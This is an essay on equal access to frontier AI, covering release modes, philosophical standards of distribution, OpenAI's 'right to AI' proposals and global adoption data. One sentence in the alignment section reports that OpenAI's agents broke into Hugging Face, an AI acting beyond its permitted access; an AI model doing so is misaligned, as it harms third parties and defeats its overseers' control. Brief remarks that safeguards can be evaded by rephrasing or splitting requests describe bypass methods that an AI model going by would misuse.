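# Equal access to advanced AI: what it would mean and how it competes with safety

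## What counts as access to advanced AI?

Equal access to advanced AI is the proposal that governments and AI companies should aim to give people, organisations and countries comparable use of the most capable AI systems, and should rank that aim beside keeping those systems safe. A handful of companies build the systems and decide, sometimes together with governments, who may use them. Supporters of equal access worry about the people this leaves out, while opponents worry about what some people would do with the systems if everybody had them. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "access", which can mean several quite different things.

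### Frontier models and why few companies build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models that exist at a given time. "General" means that people can use the same model to draft a contract, write software or work through a chemistry problem. Models lose frontier status quickly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) listed Llama 3.1, DeepSeek v3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the highest-scoring language models of early 2025, and none of them was still at the frontier by late 2026. Anyone who promises continuing access to a frontier model therefore has to keep providing newer ones.

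A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine what output it produces from a given input. Developers set them by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

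Unlike most software, a finished AI model also costs a company money each time someone uses it. Every answer takes chip time, and newer "reasoning" systems take more because they generate intermediate steps before the final answer. A company that gives a million more people access needs enough chips to serve them.

Few companies have the necessary money, chips and specialists, and governments can withhold the chips. A US licensing rule of November 2026 aims to limit how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that trains its models on rented machines, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if the rule cuts it off completely, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A cheaper method is distillation,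 in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it requires an existing teacher, distillation helps trailing developers catch up but does not directly advance the frontier. The teacher's owner can also obstruct it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do.

### Alignment, misuse and safeguards

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers and users may intend different things, and some writers add the values of a community or of society as a whole, so it matters whose intentions a system is aligned with. OpenAI had an alignment failure in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

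Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Better alignment does not remove it, because a system that does exactly what its user wants is also a better tool for a fraudster. According to *Distribution*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, wider access to advanced AI makes it more likely that someone will do harm with it, while tight control makes misuse by officials and elites more likely.

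Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what a model will do for a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. How well safeguards work also depends on whose computers the model runs on.

### Five ways a model reaches people

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways developers can release a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and argues that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and risks harder to control. Five points on this scale cover most current practice.

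Access is most restricted when a developer keeps a model for its own staff. Outsiders cannot use it and may not know it exists. The developer pays for all the computing, and only the developer can monitor or stop the model's use. Such models still affect everyone else. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use them to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this internal use as "upstream" of public products because it influences which products appear and when. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, and the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats that lack of information as a governance problem in its own right. Late in 2026, OpenAI agreed to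 give four independent evaluators "deep access" to its internal models, ITPro reports, but this access is for inspecting the models rather than using them for other work.

The next level is restricted access, where a developer or a government approves the users. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that in June 2026 OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Restricted access has only an approximate place on the line, because approved users might get a chat window, a programming interface or even the weights, and their model may be stronger than any on the open market. The developer usually runs the model on its own or rented machines, charges customers for the computing, and can monitor traffic and revoke permission. Solaiman points out that these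 restrictions can fail because approved users share passwords and screens, and those who hold the weights can pass on a copy. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

A chat subscription is the familiar form of access. The user types a request into a website or app and gets an answer. She cannot alter the model, and she may not be able to tell whether a poor answer came from the model or from a filter the company added. The developer can log conversations, set limits, close accounts and replace the model overnight. It pays for the chips and recovers the money through subscriptions, often with a small free allowance for people who don't subscribe.

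With a programming interface (API), the user's own software sends the requests, so a business can build the model into its products, connect it to its databases and send requests around the clock. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The developer still runs the model and can cap the number of requests or cut a customer off. Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as capability through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Customers typically pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, according to a comparison by Solaiman and colleagues.

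Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere, retrain it, and keep using the same version indefinitely. The developer does not see how people use the model and cannot recall the copies. Hosting sites can delete their files, which stops casual users but does not remove existing copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers also have few ways to trace modified versions.

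Users who run open weights themselves must also pay for the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision. At about $25,000 each in early 2025, those chips cost $200,000, not counting servers, electricity or staff. They also estimate that running a model takes about a fifth more memory than the weights alone. By that rule of thumb, GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the Chinese company Z.AI released in November 2026, would need around twelve such chips, or $300,000 at the same prices. Users can run much smaller distilled models on a personal computer, but then they no longer have the frontier model. They can also pay another company to host the large model, but that company can then monitor them and cut them off.

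### Availability, quality and quantity

Access to a model, in the useful sense, means being able to use it in practice, given its price, limits and conditions. The form in which a developer releases a model reveals little about who has this access. For example, a model can be open even if most university laboratories cannot afford to run it.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides access into availability, quality and quantity. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with considerable autonomy, but the division works for AI models generally.

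Availability has two layers in their account. The structural layer is whether the product is sold where a person lives, whether the law permits it, and whether the necessary infrastructure exists. The other layer is whether that person can afford it, can get it in a language they read, and knows how to use it. Some people could use agents but choose not to, so a gap in use does not by itself prove that a barrier exists.

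Quality covers what Sharp and colleagues call core intelligence (knowledge, reasoning and planning), along with speed, reliability, the ability to use outside tools such as databases, and disposition (behavioural tendencies). An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do damage in customer service. They expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Core intelligence determines how difficult a task an agent can manage, and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Even if intelligence became cheap, a few software platforms and banks could still decide whose agents may connect to their systems.

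Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run. Someone with a hundred agents can try a hundred approaches to a problem at once, and research cited by Sharp and colleagues found that adding agents can improve performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. Several mediocre agents may beat one better agent. The gains can shrink sharply when the agents are nearly identical, because their outputs overlap. Since quantity can partly make up for quality, a measure of inequality based on only one dimension is likely to be wrong. If a government gave every adult a free account, it would close most of the gap in availability but might leave the gaps in quality and quantity unchanged.

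### Using AI, profiting from it and governing it

Companies and politicians often describe wider access as "democratising AI". *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means letting more people use AI systems. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build them. Democratising profits means sharing the profits from AI beyond the companies that earn them. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including whether to release a model.

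Equal access in the ordinary sense concerns the first of these, use, and someone can have it without the other three. A person with a free chat account, for example, has only use. A country that taxed AI companies and paid the proceeds to its citizens would share profits with people who might never use a model. The four can also conflict. If the public votes against releasing a model, governance becomes more democratic, but fewer people can use the model. Publishing a model's weights widens use and development, but the public can't reverse the decision later.

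Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should come first, because someone has to settle these conflicts and the people affected have a claim to take part. That seems broadly right to the extent that the conflicts are real. But people who have never used a capable model may be poorly placed to judge what others should be allowed to do with it, in which case some use has to come before good governance.

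### A student, a hospital and a ministry

Three hypothetical customers use an AI product offered under one name. One is a student in Addis Ababa who has the free version on her phone. She holds one conversation at a time until she reaches the daily limit. She writes in Amharic and will probably get weaker answers, because models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data.

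A hospital buys access to the same model through the programming interface, connects it to its patient records and uses it to summarise 1,000 consultations a day. If each consultation takes 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, this costs $22.50 a day at the early-2025 prices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hospital has also fine-tuned the model on its own notes, so the summaries follow the format its doctors expect.

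A government ministry runs several hundred agents in parallel over a weekend to check 40,000 benefit claims, and gives them tools to approve payments. At 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output per claim, this costs $18,000 at the same prices, which a ministry can easily afford and the student can't.

All three would say in a survey that they had access to the product. If the developer withdrew it, the hospital's doctors would go back to typing and the ministry would have to find clerks to read the claims. How much the student would lose depends on what else she has to study with. Sharp and colleagues expect people with the fewest alternatives to rely on agents most.

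## What would equal access mean?

A proposal for equal access has to specify what to distribute and by what rule. Philosophers treat these as separate questions. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) calls the thing distributed (resources, welfare or capabilities, for example) the "justice metric" and the rule the "distribution principle". Supporters of equal access to AI can disagree about both. One may want everybody to have the same number of tokens, while another only wants nobody to lose a job or a court case because they lacked a decent model.

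Five standards cover most proposals for equal access, and most of the arguments for them predate chatbots by decades. The first is a guaranteed minimum, which gives everyone some level of access even if others have more. The second is an equal share, which gives each person the same amount and quality of AI use. The third requires only that the same best model be on sale to everyone. The fourth requires that people be equally able to benefit from AI, and the fifth limits how much AI anyone may use.

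### Goods, satisfaction and capabilities

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), measured how well off people are by their "primary goods", the things any rational person is presumed to want whatever else they want. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. His first principle of justice gives everyone the same basic liberties. His second allows social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The latter condition is called the difference principle. A Rawlsian could plausibly add AI use to the list of primary goods because, like income, it helps with almost any purpose.

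Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" about goods. What a person can do with the same goods depends on her health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, so people with equal goods can still be very unequal. Sen's main example is a man with a physical disability. A utilitarian, who maximises total satisfaction, would give him less income than others if he turned income into satisfaction less efficiently. Rawls's difference principle would give him neither more nor less on account of his disability. Equalising everyone's total satisfaction would help him, but not if he had a cheerful enough temperament. Sen concluded that all three approaches leave out what he called basic capabilities, a person's ability to do basic things such as move about, feed herself and take part in the life of her community.

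Sen's argument applies quite directly to AI. Giving everyone the same number of tokens does little for people who can't read the answers. A planner who maximised total output would give computing power to the people who already use it best, and a survey of satisfaction would miss people who are content with a weak model because they have never tried a strong one. *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), a column in the Manila Bulletin, agrees with Sen, apparently without naming him. It argues that human rights are about capabilities, and that the rights to education, work and information presume some practical means of exercising them.

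Sen conceded that his standard is hard to apply, because someone has to weigh one capability against another and the weights will vary between cultures. Cohen's reply, also titled *Equality of What?*, proposed "equality of access to advantage" instead. On that view, people have a complaint if circumstances they didn't choose keep them from using AI, but not if they could easily use it and choose not to.

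### Three subscribers

Suppose a care worker, a bookkeeper and a software consultant use the same company's AI. Each month, the care worker gets one hour of a smaller model's working time on the free plan, the bookkeeper pays $20 for ten hours of the company's best public model, and the consultant pays $200 for a hundred hours of it. The care worker reads English slowly and gets half as much out of an hour as the other two would. These figures are invented, and real plans differ in more ways, but the example is enough to show how the standards differ. The table shows how many hours a month each person would get under each standard if the company had 111 hours to distribute.

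| Standard | Care worker | Bookkeeper | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present plans | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 5 hours | 5 | 10 | 96 |
| Equal share | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Same best model on sale to everyone | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Equal capability to benefit | about 56 | about 28 | about 28 |
| Ceiling of 10 hours | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) is the best-known defence of the guaranteed minimum. Frankfurt held that everyone should have enough and that, if they did, it would not matter morally that some had more. On his view, the care worker has a claim to four more hours, probably on a better model, and the gap between the bookkeeper and the consultant needs no remedy. Meeting that claim would take only four of the consultant's hundred hours.

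It is hard to decide how much access is enough. Adam Smith observed that in most of the Europe of his day a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen often cites this analysis because it shows that a society's wealth and customs affect what counts as a necessity. *Access to Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) considers whether AI is on a similar path, in which a new technology begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people can no longer participate meaningfully in society without it.

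Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) offers a way to set the level. It argues that equality is about how people relate to one another, and that a society owes its members whatever they need to function as equals, at work and as citizens, without being dominated. If employers begin to expect AI-polished applications, or a benefits office starts to deal mainly with software agents, five hours of a weak model may not be enough, even though nobody needed any ten years ago. Anderson's minimum therefore has to rise as other people use more AI. Frankfurt would have resisted this, because he wanted people to work out what they need for their own lives without looking at what their neighbours have.

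An equal share gives each of the three subscribers 37 hours. Frankfurt argued against this kind of division with an example in which ten people have a disease that kills anyone who gets fewer than five units of medicine, and there are only forty units. Equal division gives each person four, so everyone dies. Similarly, if preparing a court case takes forty hours of a model's work, an equal share leaves all three subscribers just short, while under the present plans one of them could do it. The share is also smaller when the group is more like a real customer base, in which most people pay nothing. With ninety people on the free plan, nine on the $20 plan and one on the $200 plan, dividing the 280 hours equally gives each person 2.8. Nobody would keep paying $200 for that, so the company would have less money to buy computing and the total hours would probably fall.

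The third standard changes nothing in the table, because the best model is already on sale to all three subscribers. If the care worker takes home $2,000 a month, the $200 top plan would cost her a tenth of her pay, compared with a fiftieth for a consultant who takes home $10,000. The standard is equality of opportunity in the formal sense that the seller applies the same rules to everyone. Rawls also asked for fair equality of opportunity, which Gabriel (2022) explains in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* as people of similar ability having roughly equal prospects whatever their class, race or sex. But the formal standard still rules out restricted releases such as that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a buyer with $200 could not get without government approval.

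Under equal capability, the care worker receives about twice as many hours as the others because she gets less from each one. Extra hours may be the wrong remedy, though. An interface in her first language might double what she gets from an hour, and then giving everyone 37 hours would be enough. Sen also limited his claim to basic capabilities. A follower of Sen would want her to be able to understand a letter from her doctor, but wouldn't insist that she be able to ship as much software as the consultant.

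Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991) set out a related view, which he called the Priority View, that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. This favors giving the next available hour to whoever is worst off, although a large enough gain to the consultant can still outweigh a small gain to the care worker. Her claim is strong because she has little, and it would be just as strong if the other two did not exist.

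Rawls's difference principle is stricter about the worst off, yet it might allow the $200 plan. If the consultant pays more than his hundred hours cost to provide, and the surplus funds the free plan, the inequality benefits the care worker. That defence may not satisfy Gabriel, who writes mainly about AI inside institutions such as courts, lenders and welfare offices. He argues that such AI must leave the worst off at least as well off as any other design of the system would. Applied to subscriptions, this means that one free hour is not enough if the company could afford to give five. Sen objected generally to rules that always put the worst off first, because they ignore how much others lose and how many of them there are. Such a rule would take an hour each from a million bookkeepers to give the care worker one more.

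### Levelling down and positional goods

The ceiling looks like the worst of the five. It takes ninety hours from the consultant and gives nobody anything. Transferring those hours to free users would be much easier to justify. Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, an outcome in which the better off lose and nobody gains must be better in at least one respect. One of Parfit's examples was a natural disaster that brings the better off down to everyone else's level. He thought many people would find it hard to believe that this was good news in any way. Some egalitarians accept the conclusion and point out that an outcome can be better in one respect and much worse overall.

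Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), showed that the objection is much weaker for positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much of them other people have. Their main example is education. A degree helps a person get a job partly by putting her ahead of applicants without one, so when other people get more education, hers is worth less in the job market even though she knows as much as before.

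Suppose the bookkeeper and the consultant bid for the same contract, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the hours of AI work behind the bid. If the bookkeeper has ten hours and the consultant has a hundred, the bookkeeper wins about one time in eleven. If both are limited to ten hours, she wins half the time. The limit greatly improves her chances without giving her any extra hours, so levelling down does benefit someone in this case. Raising her to a hundred hours would also give her an even chance, but the two bids would then use 200 hours of AI work instead of 20.

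In cases like this, levelling down the good does not level down people's wellbeing. That is why Brighouse and Swift thought their argument should also persuade people who don't care about equality for its own sake. A follower of Parfit who wants to help the worse off may have to limit what the better off can buy. A follower of Frankfurt has to accept that in a contest such as litigation, "enough" depends on what the other side has. *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press) reports that large law firms are developing their own models while people who represent themselves are still unsure whether they may use AI in court.

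The argument is limited because most goods are only partly positional. The consultant may have spent most of his ninety hours on software that his customers wanted, or on understanding his own illness, and the ceiling would take away those benefits along with his advantage in bidding. The ceiling also works only if it applies to every bidder. Brighouse and Swift noted that it is often possible to weaken the link between the good and the prize instead. The client awarding the contract could ask for two-page bids or interview the bidders in person, and the consultant could keep his hours. These grounds would justify a general ceiling only if AI were mostly useful for beating other people. That is an empirical question, and it seems unlikely for uses like medical advice or translation. Rules about what each side may use in a contest are much easier to defend.

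### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

Gabriel points out that Rawls's list of basic liberties can vary with a society's economic and technological circumstances, and that a new right belongs on the list if people need that protection to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Gabriel uses this test to support a right to privacy, and a right to use AI would have to pass it too.

The most prominent version comes from OpenAI. In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), Chris Lehane, who leads the company's policy work, called for treating access to AI as a right and compared it to electricity and clean water. His framework has six parts: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. On compute, he stated that the right does not extend to "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He wants everyone to have a set of good tools at no charge, and he noted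 that most OpenAI users were already on free plans.

Lehane proposes a guaranteed minimum. The "improvement" part suggests that this minimum would rise over time, since he wants people to have AI that keeps getting better, but he does not say how far it may lag behind the frontier. The literacy part, which includes teaching about AI in schools and at work, goes some way towards Sen's standard. Nothing in the essay supports an equal share or a ceiling, and Lehane also gives up the third standard in his sentence about frontier systems. He does not say who would have to provide the free tools if companies stopped offering them. This is a serious gap in a proposed right, because a person can only claim a right against somebody with a duty to fulfil it.

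OpenAI's later statements mostly keep to the minimum. In January 2026 Lehane urged candidates in the US midterm elections to support free access to basic AI tools, Jones (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*. In April the company published a 13-page policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper's "right to AI" would ensure that schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities can afford foundational models, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. Affordable access is a weaker goal than the free access Lehane urged in January, but a foundational model may be considerably more than a basic tool.

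OpenAI's leaders have promised more than its policy staff have. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that AI should be available to everyone to use "as much as they need". They also set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Giving people as much as they need comes closest to Frankfurt's idea that everyone should have enough, with "enough" set very high. It would not give everyone an equal share, because needs differ. Everyone could also have a personal AGI while a few had far stronger systems, so the promise does not settle how large a frontier gap would be acceptable.

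Public opinion does not settle whether equal access means a guaranteed minimum or equal shares. OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reports that strong majorities in a survey of 5,000 people thought AI should be free and accessible to all, but supporters of either meaning could agree with that statement. The report is also the company's own account of the result.

*Position* (2025), an academic paper, uses the phrase "Right to AI" differently, to mean a right of individuals and communities to shape, critique and govern the AI infrastructure that affects them. It draws on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks arrangements by how much real power they give the public. In Seger and colleagues' terms, this right would democratise the governance of AI, while Lehane's would democratise its use.

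### A share of the computing

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman also wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income, the proposal to pay everyone a regular sum of money. Each person would start with an equal share of the computing power that runs a future model (he called it GPT-7) and could use it, resell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

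The right to resell changes the standard. Suppose the three subscribers start with 37 hours each, and the care worker keeps five and sells 32 to the consultant at $2 an hour, the rate paid plans charge. She gains $64 a month and he is back up to 69 hours. Universal basic compute would then equalise what people own but let use become unequal again, so it would be as much a way of sharing AI's profits as of sharing AI. She may well prefer the money, and a rule against selling would be paternalistic. But if the consultant uses the extra hours to outbid people like the bookkeeper, the sale harms someone who took no part in it. In the group of a hundred subscribers, each share is 2.8 hours, worth $5.60 a month at the same price, so the value of a share depends heavily on how much computing there is to divide.

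A position paper described in Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* models how demand for AI could run into limits on energy, network capacity and computing. It finds that access to AI outputs would shrink over time, even if the models keep improving, unless companies change how they deliver those outputs. A fixed share of a growing supply would be worth more each year, but people would also need more AI if every employer and public office came to expect AI-assisted work.

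Sen's objection also applies to equal slices of chip time, because people differ in what they can do with them. Equal slices would also leave a gap in quality if the developer kept its best model for internal use and let the public use their slices on the second best.

### What the seller gains

A company that sells AI stands to gain from a right to AI, particularly if the state pays. Salvaggio (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. In its April paper, OpenAI asks policymakers to treat access to language models as they once treated electricity and the internet, and even to subsidise it. It moves straight from discussing schools, libraries and underserved communities to requesting faster expansion of energy infrastructure, with investment credits and subsidies. Salvaggio objects that those communities bear the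 most direct burdens of data centres. He also points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to state-level regulation or to the bill's details rather than to public computing.

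Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher about the April paper as a whole, calling it communications work that provides "cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*). He argues that social changes on the scale it describes will not happen without heavy political effort.

The usual reply is that a proposal can serve its author and still be right. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the conversation. She did not dismiss the paper for that reason, but she wanted to make sure that the conversation does not end with the company that started it. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* similarly argues that suspicion of self-interest is warranted, but that OpenAI's paper is more comprehensive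 than anything governments have produced.

OpenAI has since funded outside work on its ideas. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 projects, worth $1 million in total plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's programming interface, with results due in 2027. The European Centre for International Political Economy will draft a practical framework for a "Right to AI". IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, will evaluate the right by studying what researchers need to turn access into scientific progress, including training, engineering support and local infrastructure, which is close to Sen's question. The grants involve more people in developing these ideas, but OpenAI, which sells the technology, chose the recipients and is paying them.

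What the seller would gain or lose from a given version of the right is a better test of self-interest than motive. If governments buy subscriptions for people who can't afford them, OpenAI gains customers. If people can instead use a rival's model, an open-weight model or a public cluster like CalCompute, OpenAI gains far fewer customers and may lose some. Lehane's essay does ask for easy switching between products and for users to be able to take their data with them, and a company with a billion users has more to lose from that than its smaller competitors.

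## How unequal is access today, and what would it cost to widen it?

Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) at least once in the spring of 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Some of the rest could use AI and choose not to. But for many others, the price of a subscription is not the first obstacle, and even a guaranteed minimum, the least demanding of the main standards for equal access, would have to reach them.

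### Who uses AI

Microsoft bases the estimates in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) on anonymised data about what people do on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) used the same measure for the previous year.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
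|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as most news coverage of these figures says, but it has hardly changed in relative terms. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South (about 5.2%, from a lower base) than in the North (4.7%). If both keep growing at similar proportional rates, the gap in percentage points will keep widening until so few non-users remain in the North that growth there slows.

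AI use varies much more between countries than between the two blocs. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Microsoft counts both in the North, a label that Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja* calls misleading. Cambodia had the lowest rate in late 2025, at 5.1%, according to Mreža's *Globalno usvajanje AI 16,3% u 2025. godini, veći jaz sjevera i juga*. The United States, where most of the best-known models come from, ranked 21st, with only 33% according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* gives Finland 30.6% and Norway 49.4%, although both countries are rich and almost everyone there is online. Jordan, though much poorer, ranks two places above Finland. These differences probably have more to do with habits, employers and government campaigns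 than with access.

The estimates are also rough. They count a single visit to any of 19 tools the same as daily use, according to Forsal.pl. The data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing, according to News.gr's *Το χάσμα χρήσης της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης ανάμεσα στις πλούσιες και φτωχές χώρες*, so they are presumably weaker where most people go online by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that some countries are assigned a regional average. China's first-quarter rate of 16.4% is far below what Chinese official statistics suggest, and ETN reports that it will probably rise when Microsoft includes more services in its next count.

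The world total may also be too low. About 5.3 billion people are of working age, and 18.8% of them is about a billion users across all AI tools. OpenAI claims a billion for ChatGPT alone. Its figure includes people over 64 and may count some people twice, but it leaves out the millions who use only a rival product.

The gap looks much steeper when the comparison is between rich and poor countries proper. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

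| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High income | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle income | 4.7% |
| Low income | 0.7% |

The upper-middle figure is low partly because that group includes China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The World Bank also reports that developing countries supplied more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025, but 6.8 billion people, about 85% of the world's population, live in low- and middle-income countries. If they make up about half of the users, a person in a rich country is still between five and six times as likely to be a user as a person elsewhere.

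Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its own records to compare each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition of this index, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per head had about 0.7% higher use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. This is a correlation for one company's product, and people use Claude heavily for office work and programming, which are rarer in poor countries. But the index does not rely on Microsoft's adjustments, and it also shows higher use in richer countries.

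Use is uneven within countries too. Anthropic's index puts use in Washington, DC at 3.82 times what its population would predict, and in Utah at 3.78 times. The World Bank reports that women tend to use AI less than men, and that small firms trail large ones, with wider gaps for more complex uses. Counts of users can miss these wider gaps because they include both a firm that has connected a model to its accounts and one whose owner has used a chatbot once.

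### What stops people from using it

People need electricity, a device and an internet connection before an AI company's prices matter to them. According to the World Bank, fewer than half of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, and only about a quarter used the internet in 2024, compared with 93% in high-income countries. In low-income countries, a typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income, compared with about 4% in high-income countries, and a small fixed broadband plan with 5 gigabytes of data costs another 29% of monthly income.

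Two World Bank figures give a crude estimate of how much of the gap comes from being offline. If a quarter of people in low-income countries are online and 0.7% of those have adopted ChatGPT, then about 0.2% of the population has adopted it. The same calculation for high-income countries gives about 23%, more than a hundred times as much. Internet use accounts for a factor of about four in that difference, and adoption among people already online accounts for a factor of about 36.

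So putting everyone online would leave most of the measured gap in place, at least at first. Connection still matters, because many people who count as online have bad connections. The World Bank reports speeds below 25 megabits per second in low- and lower-middle-income countries and above 300 in rich ones, and about three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa have power cuts. Someone who borrows a phone and buys data by the day counts as an internet user. The factor of 36 must reflect these problems, along with language, schooling and whether people have any reason to think a chatbot would help them. Subscription prices can explain little of it, since ChatGPT has a free version.

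Al Bayan reports that Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South to electricity, internet access and digital skills. That is plausible, but Microsoft's data are weak evidence that internet access contributes to the gap, because the company uses it as an input to its estimates. Countries with little internet access will tend to get low estimates whatever their residents do.

Lack of skill limits access to AI, starting with basic literacy. According to the World Bank, 89% of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. The Bank also surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Those that did not use AI most often gave lack of knowledge or high cost as their main reason. Jorge, who runs a software firm with six employees in San Salvador, uses AI to take on work he couldn't otherwise handle. His main difficulty is finding people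 who understand what AI can and cannot do for a given task.

Language affects both whether people use AI and what they get from it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries whose languages are scarce in training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) notes that many African languages are scarce in this way. A gap can close quickly when developers have the data and a reason to use them, as happened with Japanese. Earlier models scored around 50% on Japanese professional exams and recent ones score above 90%, according to JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual e amplia distância* (2026).

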